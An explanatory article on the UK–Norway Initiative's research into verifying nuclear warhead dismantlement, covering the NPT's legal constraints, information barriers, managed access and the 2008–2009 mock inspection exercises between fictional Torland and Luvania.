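# The UK–Norway Initiative: how a nuclear-weapon state and a non-nuclear-weapon state tested the verification of warhead dismantlement

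## Why checking that a warhead has been dismantled is hard for a state without nuclear weapons

The UK–Norway Initiative is a research collaboration begun in 2007 by the United Kingdom, which has nuclear weapons, and Norway, which does not. It examines how a state without nuclear weapons could check another state's claim to be dismantling one, in preparation for a treaty that does not yet exist. No such pair of states had attempted this kind of research together before, according to the two governments' working paper, *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015). Their scientists built a measuring device that shows only pass or fail, and staged mock inspections in 2008, 2009 and 2010. With King's College London, they also ran exercises in which students played the inspectors, to study how confidence in an inspection grows.

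The difficulty is that the things an inspector would most like to see are the things that would help somebody build a bomb.

### From storage to separated parts

A warhead is the part of a nuclear weapon that explodes, as distinct from the missile or aircraft that carries it. Its core, called the pit, is made of plutonium or highly enriched uranium. These materials are fissile, meaning that their atoms can sustain an explosive chain reaction. Conventional high explosive surrounds the pit, and most modern warheads also have a second stage that releases energy by fusion.

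The US Department of Energy considers a warhead dismantled once its high explosive has been separated from its fissile components, according to *Verifying Warhead Dismantlement* (Cliff, Elbahtimy and Persbo, 2010), a history of the field for the London research organisation VERTIC. The British Ministry of Defence uses much the same test, according to *Verification of Nuclear Weapon Dismantlement* (Anderson, Beach and colleagues, 2012), a review that the ministry requested from the scientists' group British Pugwash. Neither definition requires a state to destroy the pit, the warhead's fissile core, which it could fairly easily put into a new weapon. Preventing that is a separate task, which specialists call disposition.

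The American process is the best documented. The military retires a weapon, separates it from its delivery system and puts it in storage. The Department of Energy then moves it to Pantex, a plant in Texas, where staff check it with radiation detectors within 72 hours of arrival. Workers first remove the outer casing and fittings such as tail fins or a parachute canister. In a dismantlement cell, they then separate the high explosive, the second stage and the pit. At that point the warhead ceases to exist for accounting purposes. Cliff and colleagues report that the job takes between five days and three weeks. The pits go into sealed steel containers and stay in storage at Pantex. The second stages go to a plant in Tennessee for further disassembly, and staff burn the explosive on site at Pantex.

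Heireng and Enger (2010), in *The role of non-nuclear weapons states in a disarmament regime*, written for the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, explain that an outside inspector has to establish three things about an object presented as a warhead: that it contained the right fissile material when it arrived, that nobody diverted any of that material along the way, and that all of it was destroyed or put in monitored storage. This would be fairly straightforward if the inspector could see all of the work, but in practice the inspector would only see a closed container go into a room and several closed containers come out.

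In 1967 the US government ran Field Test 34, which gives some idea of how much restricted access reduces inspectors' accuracy. Inspection teams with different levels of access followed 40 real weapons and 32 fakes through dismantlement. Anderson and colleagues report that with the least access, fewer than half of the inspectors' judgements about which weapons were genuine were correct. An inspector who called every item real would have been right 56 per cent of the time. With the most access, about 80 per cent of judgements were correct. The size of the team made little difference.

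### What the Non-Proliferation Treaty asks of each side

Field Test 34 took place a year before the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) opened for signature, and the treaty changed the problem. The text published by the United Nations disarmament office (UNODA), *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China qualify. Every other member, including Norway, is a non-nuclear-weapon state.

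Article VI of the Non-Proliferation Treaty gives every party a stake in disarmament. It commits them all, Norway as much as Britain, "to pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the nuclear arms race, on nuclear disarmament, and on a treaty on general and complete disarmament "under strict and ...". Norway and the United Kingdom (2010), in their report on the first three years of joint work, concluded from this that effective verification is an important precondition for the article's goals.

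That argument is sensible, but it goes further than the treaty's text. Article VI commits states to negotiate but gives them no right to inspect anybody's warheads, and its phrase about international control applies to the treaty on general disarmament. Article III requires non-nuclear-weapon states to accept inspections of their nuclear material by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), but Britain has no matching duty to open a warhead plant. Britain has also not set a date for giving up its weapons. In its national report for the 2026 NPT review, it shared the goal of a world without nuclear weapons but said it would keep a minimum deterrent for as long as global security required one.

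A British official who showed a Norwegian inspector how a warhead works would risk putting both countries in breach of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Article I commits the UK and the other nuclear-weapon states never to transfer nuclear weapons to anyone, and not "in any way to assist, encourage, or induce" a non-nuclear-weapon state to make them. Article II commits Norway and the other non-nuclear-weapon states not to make or acquire such weapons, and not to "seek or receive any assistance" in making them.

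Neither article mentions information or inspections, so how the treaty applies to verification depends on what counts as assistance. Anderson and colleagues describe two readings. Many take the treaty to mean that anyone who learns design information during verification may not pass it on. The UK and some other states take the stricter view that an inspection must not reveal such information to the inspector at all. Specialists call this *proliferative information* because it would help a state without nuclear weapons to make them.

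Ordinary military secrecy is a further obstacle, which Heireng and Enger think should be kept separate from non-proliferation. They consider a state's own security rules negotiable, but not non-proliferation as the NPT defines it. They suggest that the nuclear-weapon states reconsider which of their secrets foreign experts already know. Inspecting chemical weapons is easier in this respect because members of the Chemical Weapons Convention may share the composition of the banned substances for peaceful purposes such as protection.

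### How to inspect what one may not see

Specialists have developed partial solutions. An inspection begins with a *declaration*, in which the *host*, the state that owns the weapon and the site, states what it has and what it will do. The *inspecting party* can only confirm that statement or fail to confirm it. If the host declares nothing about the mass of its plutonium, for example, the inspectors have no figure to check.

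The host lets people without security clearance into a sensitive building through *managed access*, a set of agreed rules on where they go and what they may see, carry and record. Staff might drape a sheet over a machine whose shape would reveal secret information, then escort the inspectors round the rest of the room.

Radiation measurements are harder to make safe to share, because a full gamma-ray spectrum can disclose what a warhead contains and something of how its makers arranged it. Each fissile isotope gives off gamma rays at characteristic energies, and the surrounding parts absorb some of them. Burjan and Keir pointed out in *Arms Control Verification* (2007) that a weapon component, unlike mere material, has a size, a shape and a characteristic mass, any of which could be sensitive. Anderson and colleagues asked the Atomic Weapons Establishment (AWE), which builds and maintains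 Britain's warheads, whether the host could release only a harmless part of the spectrum. They recorded the reply: "If it's useful, it's too sensitive to give away."

The usual way around this problem is to test for an *attribute*, a property the declared item is expected to have. In their Trilateral Initiative of 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the IAEA chose three attributes for plutonium: that it is present, that its ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 is no more than 1 to 10, and that its mass exceeds an agreed minimum. An *information barrier* is the equipment and procedures used to take the sensitive measurement and release only the agreed answer. The detector reads the whole spectrum inside a closed box, and the inspector sees only a green or red light.

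Inspectors can rely on a green light only if they can trust the device that shows it. *Equipment authentication* is the inspecting party's check that the device is genuine and reports truthfully, since the host might, for example, have wired it to show green whatever is in front of it. *Equipment certification* is the host's check that the device is safe and leaks no secrets, since the inspectors might have hidden a recorder inside. The two checks conflict because whoever handles the device last could alter it after the other side has checked it. Anderson and colleagues describe a sequence in which the two sides examine the equipment in turn, then keep it under joint safeguards until the host receives it for use.

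Inspectors also need a *chain of custody*, an unbroken record showing that nobody has swapped, opened or diverted the item. If they put a numbered seal on a container in the evening and find the same seal intact in the morning, they have one link in that chain.

Even with a perfect chain of custody, inspectors face the *initialization problem*, the difficulty of showing that the object presented at the start is the declared warhead. If it were a dummy, they could keep its container in sight throughout the process and still certify a dismantlement that had not happened. Checking the object's attributes only partly solves the problem, because a lump of suitable plutonium would pass the test just as a weapon would.

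One response is to start the chain of custody earlier. The United Kingdom's *Verification of nuclear disarmament* (2003), the first interim report on its national research, raised the possibility of tagging a warhead as it comes off a submarine returning from patrol. Another response, from Heireng and Enger, is to redefine the purpose of the inspection. If the host gives up enough weapons-grade material for one weapon, it can build one fewer weapon, whether or not the inspected object was a warhead. This makes the inspector's job easier, but the inspection can no longer show that a warhead was dismantled, because a state with spare plutonium could hand over that material and keep the warhead.

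### Britain's own research up to 2005

Much of this vocabulary reached the Norwegians through British work. In its Strategic Defence Review of July 1998, the British government commissioned an 18-month AWE study of the skills and techniques needed to verify reductions in nuclear weapons. The resulting report, *Confidence, Security and Verification* (2000), warned that radiation measurements become less accurate as warhead designs become more complex, and that states would probably not share their designs in full. AWE therefore doubted that such measurements alone could identify warheads under a global treaty.

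The UK government announced a five-year research programme at the 2000 NPT Review Conference, with three full-time staff at AWE. The programme covered the authentication of warheads, their dismantlement, the disposition of the fissile material, and the monitoring of the wider complex of weapons plants. The researchers soon set disposition aside because they considered it covered by existing safeguards. In these papers, "authentication" means checking the warhead, not the equipment.

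The programme stood out for its access to real weapons. AWE staff took readings from the WE177 bomb and the Chevaline missile warhead, both recently withdrawn, and from the Trident warhead then in service. They measured whole warheads and separate components, in and out of containers, and also measured Chevaline through metal doors and earth-covered storage bunkers. The United Kingdom reported in 2003 that fairly simple instruments could detect the fissile material from outside, though often only from within a few metres. High-resolution instruments could in some cases estimate the material's isotopic composition, mass and part of its geometry. Such detail would help verification but could also expose secrets, and the United Kingdom warned that a recipient of the raw data might "reverse engineer" the design.

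The United Kingdom's second interim report, *Verification of nuclear disarmament* (2004), dealt with dismantlement. AWE had compared the gamma-ray signatures of three pits. Two of the same type matched within statistical error, and a third of a different type did not. This supports another method, in which inspectors compare an item's signature with a *template*, the stored signature of a known example. However, three pits are a very small sample, and someone must first confirm that the known example is genuine. In May 2002 AWE had also held a mock inspection in its warhead assembly area, with staff playing foreign inspectors who had no security clearance. The exercise disrupted operations considerably, but the UK concluded that managed access could allow such inspectors "some form of access". It did not specify how much.

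The United Kingdom's final report to the 2005 NPT Review Conference, *Verification of nuclear disarmament*, ranked authentication as the most technically challenging task. Many aspects of authentication were achievable, but often only at close range, and in some cases at the risk of exposing design information. By then AWE had tried reverse engineering on its own measurements, and the UK saw the results as clear proof that some of these techniques would have to be used with information barriers.

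The same report illustrates the trade-off with a jar of coffee. A label that reads "Coffee", with paperwork tracing the jar to a known manufacturer, identifies what is inside, while an intact foil seal and a plausible weight only corroborate it. Evidence that identifies a warhead is more persuasive, but the warhead's owner is also more likely to refuse it as too intrusive.

Britain could learn only so much in this way. Cliff and colleagues stress that security-cleared staff made all the warhead measurements in a classified setting, so the results do not carry over directly to an inspection by foreigners. Outsiders could not check the results because the UK withheld the details. Britain also worked with the United States from 2000 to 2015, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Joint U.S.-U.K. Report on Technical Cooperation for Arms Control* (2017). But both countries already had nuclear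 weapons, so neither could stand in for an inspector whom Article II forbids to learn how they work. The 2005 report ended with a cautious mention of exploring "the possibility of some collaboration", and the Norwegian researchers who took up the offer began by reviewing Britain's work.

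## How the collaboration began and how it kept weapon knowledge from passing

The UK made its offer at the 2005 NPT Review Conference. The treaty's members hold these conferences every five years, and the 2005 one ended without an agreed outcome, which Cliff and colleagues blame on deep divisions between the nuclear-weapon states and the rest. In a preface to their report, Des Browne, who became British defence secretary in 2006, recalled a widespread view that the nuclear-weapon states "had gone cold on their nuclear disarmament obligations". Joint research with a non-nuclear-weapon state was one way to answer that complaint.

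The government also faced sceptics at home. In March 2007 more than a quarter of Labour MPs voted against its plan to keep British nuclear weapons. In *The Disarmament Laboratory*, a study for the Finnish Institute of International Affairs, Plant (2019) argues that the verification work helped the Labour leadership reassure these sceptics, though he does not treat this as the only motive.

Norway took up the offer. In 2006 it set up a study group on disarmament and non-proliferation, with experts from several Norwegian research institutes, to find areas where scientists from nuclear-weapon and non-nuclear-weapon states could work together. Late that year the Norwegian Radiation Protection Authority (NRPA), the UK Ministry of Defence and VERTIC started a technical exchange. Meanwhile, the study group began a critical review of Britain's earlier research.

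About 20 people then met in London in March 2007, according to Persbo and Bjørningstad (2008), who worked at VERTIC and the NRPA. Four Norwegian institutes took part: the NRPA, the Institute for Energy Technology (IFE), the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment (FFI) and the seismic research centre NORSAR. The Ministry of Defence and AWE represented the UK, and VERTIC also attended. The participants agreed that an unclassified exchange was feasible and chose two subjects, information barriers and managed access.

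### What each party was there to do

Norway and the United Kingdom wanted the collaboration to create scenarios in which both could explore verification without risking proliferation, to help each side understand the problems the other faced, and to encourage discussion of how a non-nuclear-weapon state could take part in verification. These objectives did not commit them to producing a method that would work on a real warhead. Cliff and colleagues report that an important aim for the UK was to show non-nuclear-weapon states how complicated dismantlement is, and that workable inspection procedures would have been a bonus.

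AWE did the technical work on the British side, and the Ministry of Defence funded and oversaw it. Norway's foreign ministry paid for the Norwegian side, according to *NWS and NNWS* (Høibråten, 2011), a talk by FFI's chief scientist. IFE and FFI provided the buildings for the first exercises and built the Norwegian copy of the measuring device. NORSAR, which monitors the world for nuclear test explosions, brought experience of another kind of verification. The NRPA, Norway's radiation regulator, had helped start the exchange.

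VERTIC was the independent observer. Its staff followed the joint planning team and wrote the fullest outside account of the early work, the report by Cliff and colleagues. The Carnegie Corporation of New York, a foundation, paid for that report. VERTIC's general funders at the time included the UK Foreign Office, the Norwegian foreign ministry and the NRPA, which was a participant. Cliff and colleagues do not say who paid for VERTIC's work as observer.

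VERTIC also had ties to the project. It had helped to bring the two sides together, and Plant describes it as supporting Norway during the early talks, before it became observer and adviser. The researcher Andreas Persbo co-wrote part of the Norwegian review in 2007, was working at VERTIC by 2008, and edited and co-wrote the observer's report in 2010. That report is often critical of the exercises, so these ties do not discredit it. But it was written by people who had helped to shape the project, and nobody carried out a separate audit.

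### What the Norwegian reviewers objected to

The study group published its review in 2007 as two discussion papers, which Cliff and colleagues summarise. Persbo and Morten Bremer-Maerli wrote the paper on Britain's reports to the NPT conferences. They called the reports valuable and timely, but also fragmented and "in part driven by a technological opportunism". They meant that the British researchers had tended to start from the methods already available. Persbo and Bremer-Maerli would have started from what an inspector needs to establish, and then looked for technology that could do it.

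The charge has some support, since Plant records that Britain planned to measure Trident warheads "on an opportunity basis". But because the weapon was still in service, AWE may have had no other way to get access to the warheads.

Persbo and Bremer-Maerli also thought the British had neglected the role of people in verification. The UK papers discussed staff only in connection with security risks and clearances. The reviewers wanted research on how poorly trained or unmotivated staff could spoil an inspection, and on how working together might build trust.

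They then argued that states would more readily accept a device if its measurements could not reveal classified information and if it was simple, used familiar technology, and was passive. A passive instrument records only the radiation that an object gives off on its own, while an active one fires neutrons or gamma rays at the object and measures the response. The reviewers also wanted either side to be able to take a device apart and work out how it functions.

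Cliff and colleagues trace these preferences to a 2000 paper from Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, so they were not held only by states without nuclear weapons. The preference for passive instruments has a drawback, because highly enriched uranium gives off much weaker radiation than plutonium and is easier to hide behind shielding.

James Acton wrote the other paper, on information barriers. Government scientists in the nuclear-weapon states had studied these devices intensively but published comparatively little. Acton argued that states might not trust the results of even a working barrier if they had played no part in developing it, so he thought it extremely important to involve them early. Since nuclear-weapon states tend to insist on making any equipment used on their warheads themselves, the study group suggested that Britain and Norway examine how much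 a non-nuclear-weapon state could take part in making it.

Acton also described two ways a host might cheat. It could remove some of the fissile material before inspectors took their measurement, leaving a warhead with what specialists call a *defect*. Or it could present a *spoof*, an object built to give off the same kind of radiation as a warhead. He asked how small a defect inspectors would need to detect, and whether they could get enough assurance without a sophisticated barrier.

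The case for joint design rested on a judgement about trust, and the group had no evidence of how inspectors react to devices that other people designed. But the case is persuasive for a box that shows only a coloured light, because an inspector who cannot see the data has little basis for trusting the result except an understanding of how the box works. The inspecting party would still have to authenticate the equipment, because knowing the design does not prove that a particular box was built to it.

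### The precautions and what they cost

Both governments faced scrutiny over whether the project might pass on information that could aid proliferation, even by accident, and so break Articles I and II of the NPT. They took six precautions, most of which made the work less like a real inspection.

The partners exchanged only unclassified information, so Norwegian scientists never had to handle British secrets and British officials never had to decide which secrets were safe to share. The rule also kept AWE's measurements of real warheads, probably the most useful data Britain had, out of the project. The partners could agree that a method looked sound, but they could not find out together whether it would work on a weapon.

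Sharing only unclassified facts does not remove the risk entirely, because harmless facts can become sensitive when combined. Each government therefore assessed its obligations under Articles I and II at the start and throughout the work. They had no agreed legal test. Persbo and Bjørningstad listed questions that were still open in 2008: whether an unintentional leak counts as assistance, what kind of leak would break international law, and whether revealing information about a weapon's non-nuclear parts would. This precaution mainly slowed the work. Heireng and Enger recall in their 2010 report for FFI that the two countries needed a while to settle on the right level of exchange.

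The countries also swapped roles for the 2008 and 2009 exercises. Norway played Torland, a fictional nuclear-weapon state dismantling a bomb, and the UK played Luvania, the fictional non-nuclear-weapon state that sent the inspectors. Had the countries kept their real roles, British hosts would have used their knowledge of warheads to decide what to hide, and Norwegian inspectors might have learned something from each refusal. Norwegian hosts had no such knowledge to reveal. The swap also made each side argue from the other's position.

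Having Norway play the host and the UK the inspector made the exercise much less realistic. The Norwegian hosts did not know which details of a dismantlement plant are the most critical, so they protected what they thought mattered most. The British inspectors reported high confidence in the 2009 inspection, but they were judging it with the experience of a country that builds warheads. A team from a country without that experience might have been easier to mislead or harder to satisfy.

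Both exercises took place in Norway, in IFE and FFI buildings that the planners had fitted out as Torland's "atomic weapons laboratory". This kept everyone away from Britain's warhead plants, where, according to the FFI report, an analyst could work out the isotopic composition of weapon material from minute traces of contamination. Inspectors could also sweep the empty rooms with ordinary radiation detectors, a step that could have caused security or proliferation problems in a real plant. But the buildings were not high-security weapons sites, and Norway and the United Kingdom acknowledged in 2012 that security had been "only played lightly" in these exercises.

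A source of cobalt-60 stood in for plutonium inside the mock bomb. Cobalt-60 is a radioactive isotope used in medicine and industry, and it cannot fuel a bomb. The UK Ministry of Defence's *UK Arms Control Verification Programme* (2010) explains that the substitute allowed the participants to discuss all the relevant technical challenges freely. It removed the danger that a reading would disclose something about weapon plutonium, but it also removed much of the technical challenge. A detector only has to recognise cobalt-60's gamma rays to identify it, whereas identifying weapons-grade plutonium also requires an estimate of the ratio between two plutonium isotopes. The first prototypes could show only whether the declared material was present, which is a weaker test than checking the three attributes chosen in the Trilateral Initiative.

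The last precaution was to base Torland's weapons complex on a generic model. The planners started with areas that any such complex might contain, such as those for receiving, storing, dismantling and dispatching weapons, and connected them by internal moves and outside transport. The Norwegians could then plan an inspection without seeing the layout of a British plant. Cliff and colleagues report that the sequence of steps followed real dismantlement operations, but that Norway altered it to imitate secrecy and make events less predictable.

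Norway and the United Kingdom regard the generic approach as a strength because other states could adapt the results to their own circumstances. But a real plant has its own layout, pipework and production schedule, so inspectors who have learned to seal a generic storeroom do not yet know whether they could seal one in a particular plant.

The precautions appear to have worked. Norway and the United Kingdom stated in 2015 that nobody had discussed or used proliferative information at any point in developing the measuring device. Their assessment is believable largely because there was so little to leak. Cliff and colleagues point out that the partners focused mainly on the proliferation risks of the exercises, and less on those of verifying a real dismantlement. Because no weapon secrets were present, the first exercises could not show whether managed access would have protected them.

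The partners later relaxed some of these restrictions. In December 2010 they held an exercise at an AWE site with each country in its real role, though in an area unconnected with warhead dismantlement. In 2012 they tested the measuring device on plutonium at Dounreay in Scotland, in the presence of inspectors from Euratom, the European nuclear safeguards body.

### What Britain could do with the United States

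Britain's research with the United States needed far less of this caution. The two countries' 1958 Mutual Defence Agreement allows them to exchange classified information about nuclear weapons, and the NPT places few restrictions on exchanges between nuclear-weapon states. The National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the US Department of Energy responsible for nuclear warheads, explains that if an experimental technique fails to conceal something, the other side already has authority to see it. The same failure in front of Norwegians might break the NPT, but Britain and the United States could try their methods on real warheads, beginning with a joint measurement campaign at AWE in April 2001.

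Plant compares Britain's work with Norway and its work with the United States during the first three years of the Norwegian collaboration. Britain and Norway held two exercises and built a very simple information barrier. In the same period, Britain and the United States measured classified American objects, held access exercises at warhead assembly plants in both countries, and worked together on information barriers and on proving the integrity of equipment. In 2011, at AWE's Burghfield plant, they monitored the dismantlement of a realistic mock weapon containing actual fissile material.

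Some of the British work that the Norwegians reviewed had come out of the UK's partnership with the United States. According to the National Nuclear Security Administration, the UK's mock inspection of May 2002 was the first formal activity in this field under the 1958 agreement, but the UK had not mentioned the United States when it told other NPT members about the exercise. The UK and the United States did not present their joint research to the wider NPT membership until 2014.

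If an inspector doubted a green light, the British hosts could, as a last resort, tell an American what had produced it, but not a Norwegian. Plant therefore thinks the disarmament value of the early work with Norway lay in "its nature rather than its content".

### Does anything rule out such work in advance?

For unclassified research, the record supports the conclusion that neither the law nor the subject matter rules out collaboration between nuclear-weapon and non-nuclear-weapon states. Norway and the United Kingdom found in 2010 that two such states can work together "and successfully manage any risks of proliferation", and one successful case is enough to show that it is possible. The National Nuclear Security Administration drew a similar conclusion from the British–American research, describing future work between the two classes of state as "exceptionally challenging" but feasible.

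The claim is much weaker for inspections of real warheads. Persbo and Bjørningstad thought that, under the strictest reading of Article I, the risks of involving international inspectors would probably be too great. That would be an a priori barrier that no exercise could remove, because it depends on how governments interpret the treaty. The UK-Norway Initiative's report (2012) on a workshop with 12 other non-nuclear-weapon states records a related point from the discussions, that non-proliferation is a treaty obligation and not simply a concern.

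Norway and the United Kingdom judged that a non-nuclear-weapon state could feasibly help maintain the chain of custody during dismantlement. But they said its possible role in solving the initialization problem was unclear, because nobody had yet found a technical solution.

Norway was also a convenient partner. Both countries belong to NATO, and workshop participants counted the Norwegians' excellent English among the reasons for the project's success. Britain has not tried this arrangement with a non-nuclear-weapon state that it distrusts. Norway has since continued the research as one of four partner countries. DSA (2024), the Norwegian radiation authority that succeeded the NRPA, reports on a recent exercise at Sandia, an American nuclear weapons laboratory. Its topic was whether a state without nuclear weapons can confirm that disarmament is happening.

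## December 2008: negotiating the terms of an inspection

The mock inspection had two parts, and the first was a negotiation. In December 2008 the British team, in its swapped role as inspectors from Luvania, visited Torland's mock weapons laboratory in Norway. The team and its Norwegian hosts had to work out what the inspectors could see and measure when they returned in June 2009.

### Ten Odin bombs and four layers of agreement

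In the scenario, Torland declared that it would dismantle its ten remaining Odin gravity bombs, which have no engine and are dropped from aircraft. According to Høibråten, the planners imagined each as a plutonium weapon with the explosive power of 30,000 tons of TNT. Torland invited Luvania to verify the dismantlement of one of the ten. The job would be complete when the bomb's pit was in a monitored store.

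Høibråten explains that the planners chose one warhead out of many because they considered it the easiest task. The choice also meant that Luvania did not have to consider whether Torland had declared all its Odins or would really dismantle the other nine.

To make the setting believable, the planners wrote a history for each country, covering its politics, economy and security concerns. They described Torland's whole arsenal, drew up a timeline of its nuclear tests, and gave both teams invented public information to study.

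They also built a legal framework with four layers. The top layer was Article VI of the real NPT. The second was the Portland Pact, an imaginary disarmament treaty between Torland and Luvania alone. Cliff and colleagues note that nobody wrote the pact's text, but Torland made its declaration under it. Luvania would inspect Torland without being inspected in return.

The third layer, the verification procedure, set out each side's basic rights and expected conduct, and the scope of the inspections. It provided for a *familiarisation visit*, for the inspectors to learn the site and negotiate, and a *monitoring visit*, for them to follow the bomb through dismantlement. It also allowed the host to take extra steps, at its own discretion, to support its declaration.

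The two teams still had to write the last layer, the framework monitoring agreement, during the familiarisation visit, with a short description of the dismantlement process and a list of what the inspectors would do at each stage. The planners had therefore settled the hardest political question, whether a nuclear-weapon state would admit foreign inspectors at all, before negotiations began.

### The tour and the terms

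*Presentation on the UK-Norway Initiative on Nuclear Warhead Dismantlement Verification* (Reistad, Burjan and colleagues, 2009), a briefing for NPT members, describes a dry run in November 2008 that left the Norwegian team with a lot of work to do. The role-play for the visit itself began at the inspectors' hotel, where Torland's transport picked them up. The hosts gave them access training and a series of presentations before the first round of negotiation. The inspectors then toured the site and resumed negotiations.

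Each team consisted of senior people led by a skilled negotiator. Luvania's leader told the inspectors to trace the route of everything that would leave the dismantlement process, look for weak points in the chain of custody, and propose a seal, an inspection or a measurement for each one.

The tour covered the explosives stores, the corridors, the receipt and dispatch area, the dismantlement area, the storage area and the repository. The hosts escorted the visitors closely and draped sensitive objects, but let them ask facility staff some questions. Based on what they had seen, the inspectors asked for access to specific places, permission to post people or take photographs there, and the right to seal off rooms or whole buildings. The teams also had to agree on who would place the seals and who would break them.

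By the end, the teams had agreed that the inspectors could maintain a chain of custody from when the bomb entered the dismantlement facility until its pit reached the monitored store, including during moves within or between buildings. Host staff would take all the measurements while the inspectors supervised. Each side would show the other what it planned to use early enough for both to approve it. Luvania also obtained a secure room, the inspector station, where its team could work without host staff present.

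Torland would not let the inspectors watch the two most sensitive steps, which were removing the physics package (the assembly of pit and high explosive) from the bomb casing and taking that package apart. If even one inspector failed to hand over a forbidden item, such as a mobile phone, Torland would cancel the visit. An inspector who left during one part of the visit could not rejoin the team for that part. The inspectors could write only on numbered notepads supplied by the host, who would check their notes before releasing them.

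The information barrier made agreement easier because it gave Luvania a measurement that Torland could accept. Reistad and colleagues call it instrumental to the deal. But in December the negotiators were relying on a device that nobody had yet shown to work. In May 2009 the engineers were still building the prototypes and had not begun the planned tests.

### The measurement that Torland refused

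Luvania also asked to use the information barrier on the Odin bomb itself, outside any container. A reading through a container wall shows only that the declared material is somewhere inside. If the inspectors could see the bomb during the measurement, they could be sure the green light came from it and not from some other object in the box. They made a sound argument that this would strengthen the chain of custody.

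Torland suspected a ploy and refused. Cliff and colleagues report that the suspicion was partly right, because the inspectors admitted they also wanted more time to look at the bomb's shape and outer casing. The information barrier would not have kept them from seeing these, since it hides only the detector's data.

A long look at the casing could help an honest inspector judge whether the object was an Odin, but it could also help a spy learn about the bomb's design. Torland could not allow one without the other. Draping the bomb would have hidden its shape, but it would also have brought back the doubt about what was underneath.

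British participants thought that a real host would decide such a request case by case and would probably refuse. Norway and the United Kingdom observed in 2010 that a host cannot always give explicit reasons for its judgements about security and proliferation, presumably because explaining why a feature is sensitive can reveal part of what is secret.

Before the dismantlement began in June, Torland let a few inspectors see the outer casing and supplied documents with physical details and serial numbers for them to check. The bomb stayed in its container during the information barrier measurements. Luvania therefore got some of the visual access it had wanted, but not during the measurements, when it would have strengthened Luvania's evidence.

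### How the two sides bargained

Torland's negotiators were cautious. They tried to get Luvania to state its position before giving their own, answered questions with prepared presentations, and referred difficult points to a higher authority. They released as little information as they could at first, then gradually added more, mostly where it affected neither national security nor proliferation.

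They also preferred to agree to things "in principle". Cliff and colleagues describe these provisional agreements as escape clauses that Torland could use if a dispute came up later. Norway and the United Kingdom give a more sympathetic reason. Facts that are harmless on their own can become sensitive in combination. A host that answers each request separately may notice this too late, while one that agrees provisionally can judge all the requests together. The inspectors could not easily tell whether Torland was being careful or evasive.

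The players recognised that a host could also use health and safety rules as an excuse to keep inspectors out of sensitive areas, or give way on small points to draw attention from larger ones. Even real helpfulness could be tactical, since inspectors who get quick answers spend less time on the site and disrupt less of its work.

Luvania put pressure on Torland from the start. Its negotiators insisted on a plan that could withstand international scrutiny, and reminded the hosts that Torland had invited them and that success depended on its cooperation. The British players felt strongly that Luvania's reputation would suffer badly if Torland were later found to have fooled them.

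Because of this fear, they also wanted two lines of defence at every point, so that if one failed, by accident or through tampering, they could use the other to investigate and recover. For instance, a camera might watch a door that was already sealed. Having two lines of defence means more equipment to check and more time in the host's buildings.

Accounts differ on how well the teams had prepared. Reistad and colleagues write that Luvania had a clear plan and had held several planning sessions at home. Norway and the United Kingdom later concluded that neither side had started with a comprehensive strategy, though both had parts of one.

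Torland controlled the site, the information and the equipment, but it needed a favourable verdict from Luvania to show that it had kept its word. Luvania also benefited because the inspection went only one way. When two nuclear powers inspect each other, each must expect to allow at home whatever it demands abroad. Luvania had no weapons plant to open, so it could ask for more.

In December these conditions gave the inspectors a slight advantage. By the monitoring visit in June 2009, British participants felt that the balance had reversed. Luvania had agreed to a plan and now had to carry it out. Its team also became more aware that other countries would examine its conclusions, so international scrutiny, which had been invoked to put pressure on the hosts in December, now put pressure on the inspectors. Torland also became firmer as the inspectors kept making requests outside the original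 terms.

The most likely explanation is that Luvania's power came mainly from being able to withhold agreement, and that it gave up most of this power when it accepted the plan. If so, inspectors should settle their most important demands before they sign, and an agreement "in principle" is worth less to them than to the host. The evidence for this shift in power is what participants said after one exercise, though their accounts fit the way their positions had changed.

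### Gaps in the agreement

A small working group from both teams drafted the framework monitoring agreement and circulated it to the other players for comment. Reistad and colleagues reported that the visit had far exceeded the planners' expectations. They also warned that the details were difficult to get right, even in such a basic exercise.

Both sides soon found that many details still needed negotiation before monitoring could start, though they had thought most of the issues were resolved. They had not settled, for example, whether the inspectors could have drawings of the facilities, whether photographs could show inspectors inside the buildings, or what physical measurements the inspectors could make on the bomb. They even had to discuss the surfaces the seals would stick to.

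With the monitoring visit only six months away, there was no time for another round of play, so the planners met outside the exercise to review and amend the text. They asked the British players to list the information they were missing, and supplied it in the minutes of a fictional workshop. This worked badly. Many of the British players admitted they had not read the minutes, and some of the Norwegians said it was hard to absorb a document they had not helped to write. The players did not realise how much the minutes mattered until the June visit had begun.

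The rushed timetable explains part of the trouble, and real negotiations would last longer. But the Norwegian complaint would also apply to a real treaty, because the diplomats who negotiate it may not be the people who carry it out at the plant. During the June visit, the inspectors took all the measurements themselves, although the plan reserved that task for host staff. Cliff and colleagues attribute this to misunderstandings.

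They suggest that future exercises include a second negotiating visit, and the British players would have liked one too. After a further exercise, Norway and the United Kingdom concluded in 2015 that inspectors would probably need several visits to a facility while the two sides worked out their procedures. The two countries added that only agreed, unambiguous procedures, not provisional promises, can protect either side if the other changes its behaviour.

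### What an exercise without cheating could not test

Nobody cheated in the 2008 and 2009 exercises, because the planners had not included cheating in the scenario. The British and Norwegian teams could therefore report how confident they felt, but could not measure how often inspectors would detect cheating. The organisers of Field Test 34, the American trial of 1967, did include cheating. Among other tricks, they altered equipment to give false readings of the material's purity. Cliff and colleagues give a detection rate of only four per cent.

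The planners had also decided in advance that the two sides would cooperate. NORSAR's *Research into Nuclear Disarmament* (2012) records that they told both teams the process was collaborative, and Reistad and colleagues list a mutual will to succeed among the exercise's assumptions. Torland's helpfulness therefore reveals little about how a real nuclear-weapon state would behave. At the UK-Norway Initiative's 2011 workshop, delegates from other non-nuclear-weapon states found the scenario realistic compared with inspections they knew, but warned that real inspections could be more hostile and that people of other cultures and personalities might get different results.

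The Norwegian hosts may also not have fully believed in the security concerns they were acting out. Norwegian participants later told Plant that the more realistic 2010 exercise was a turning point, when they understood that the security problems their British colleagues had described were real.

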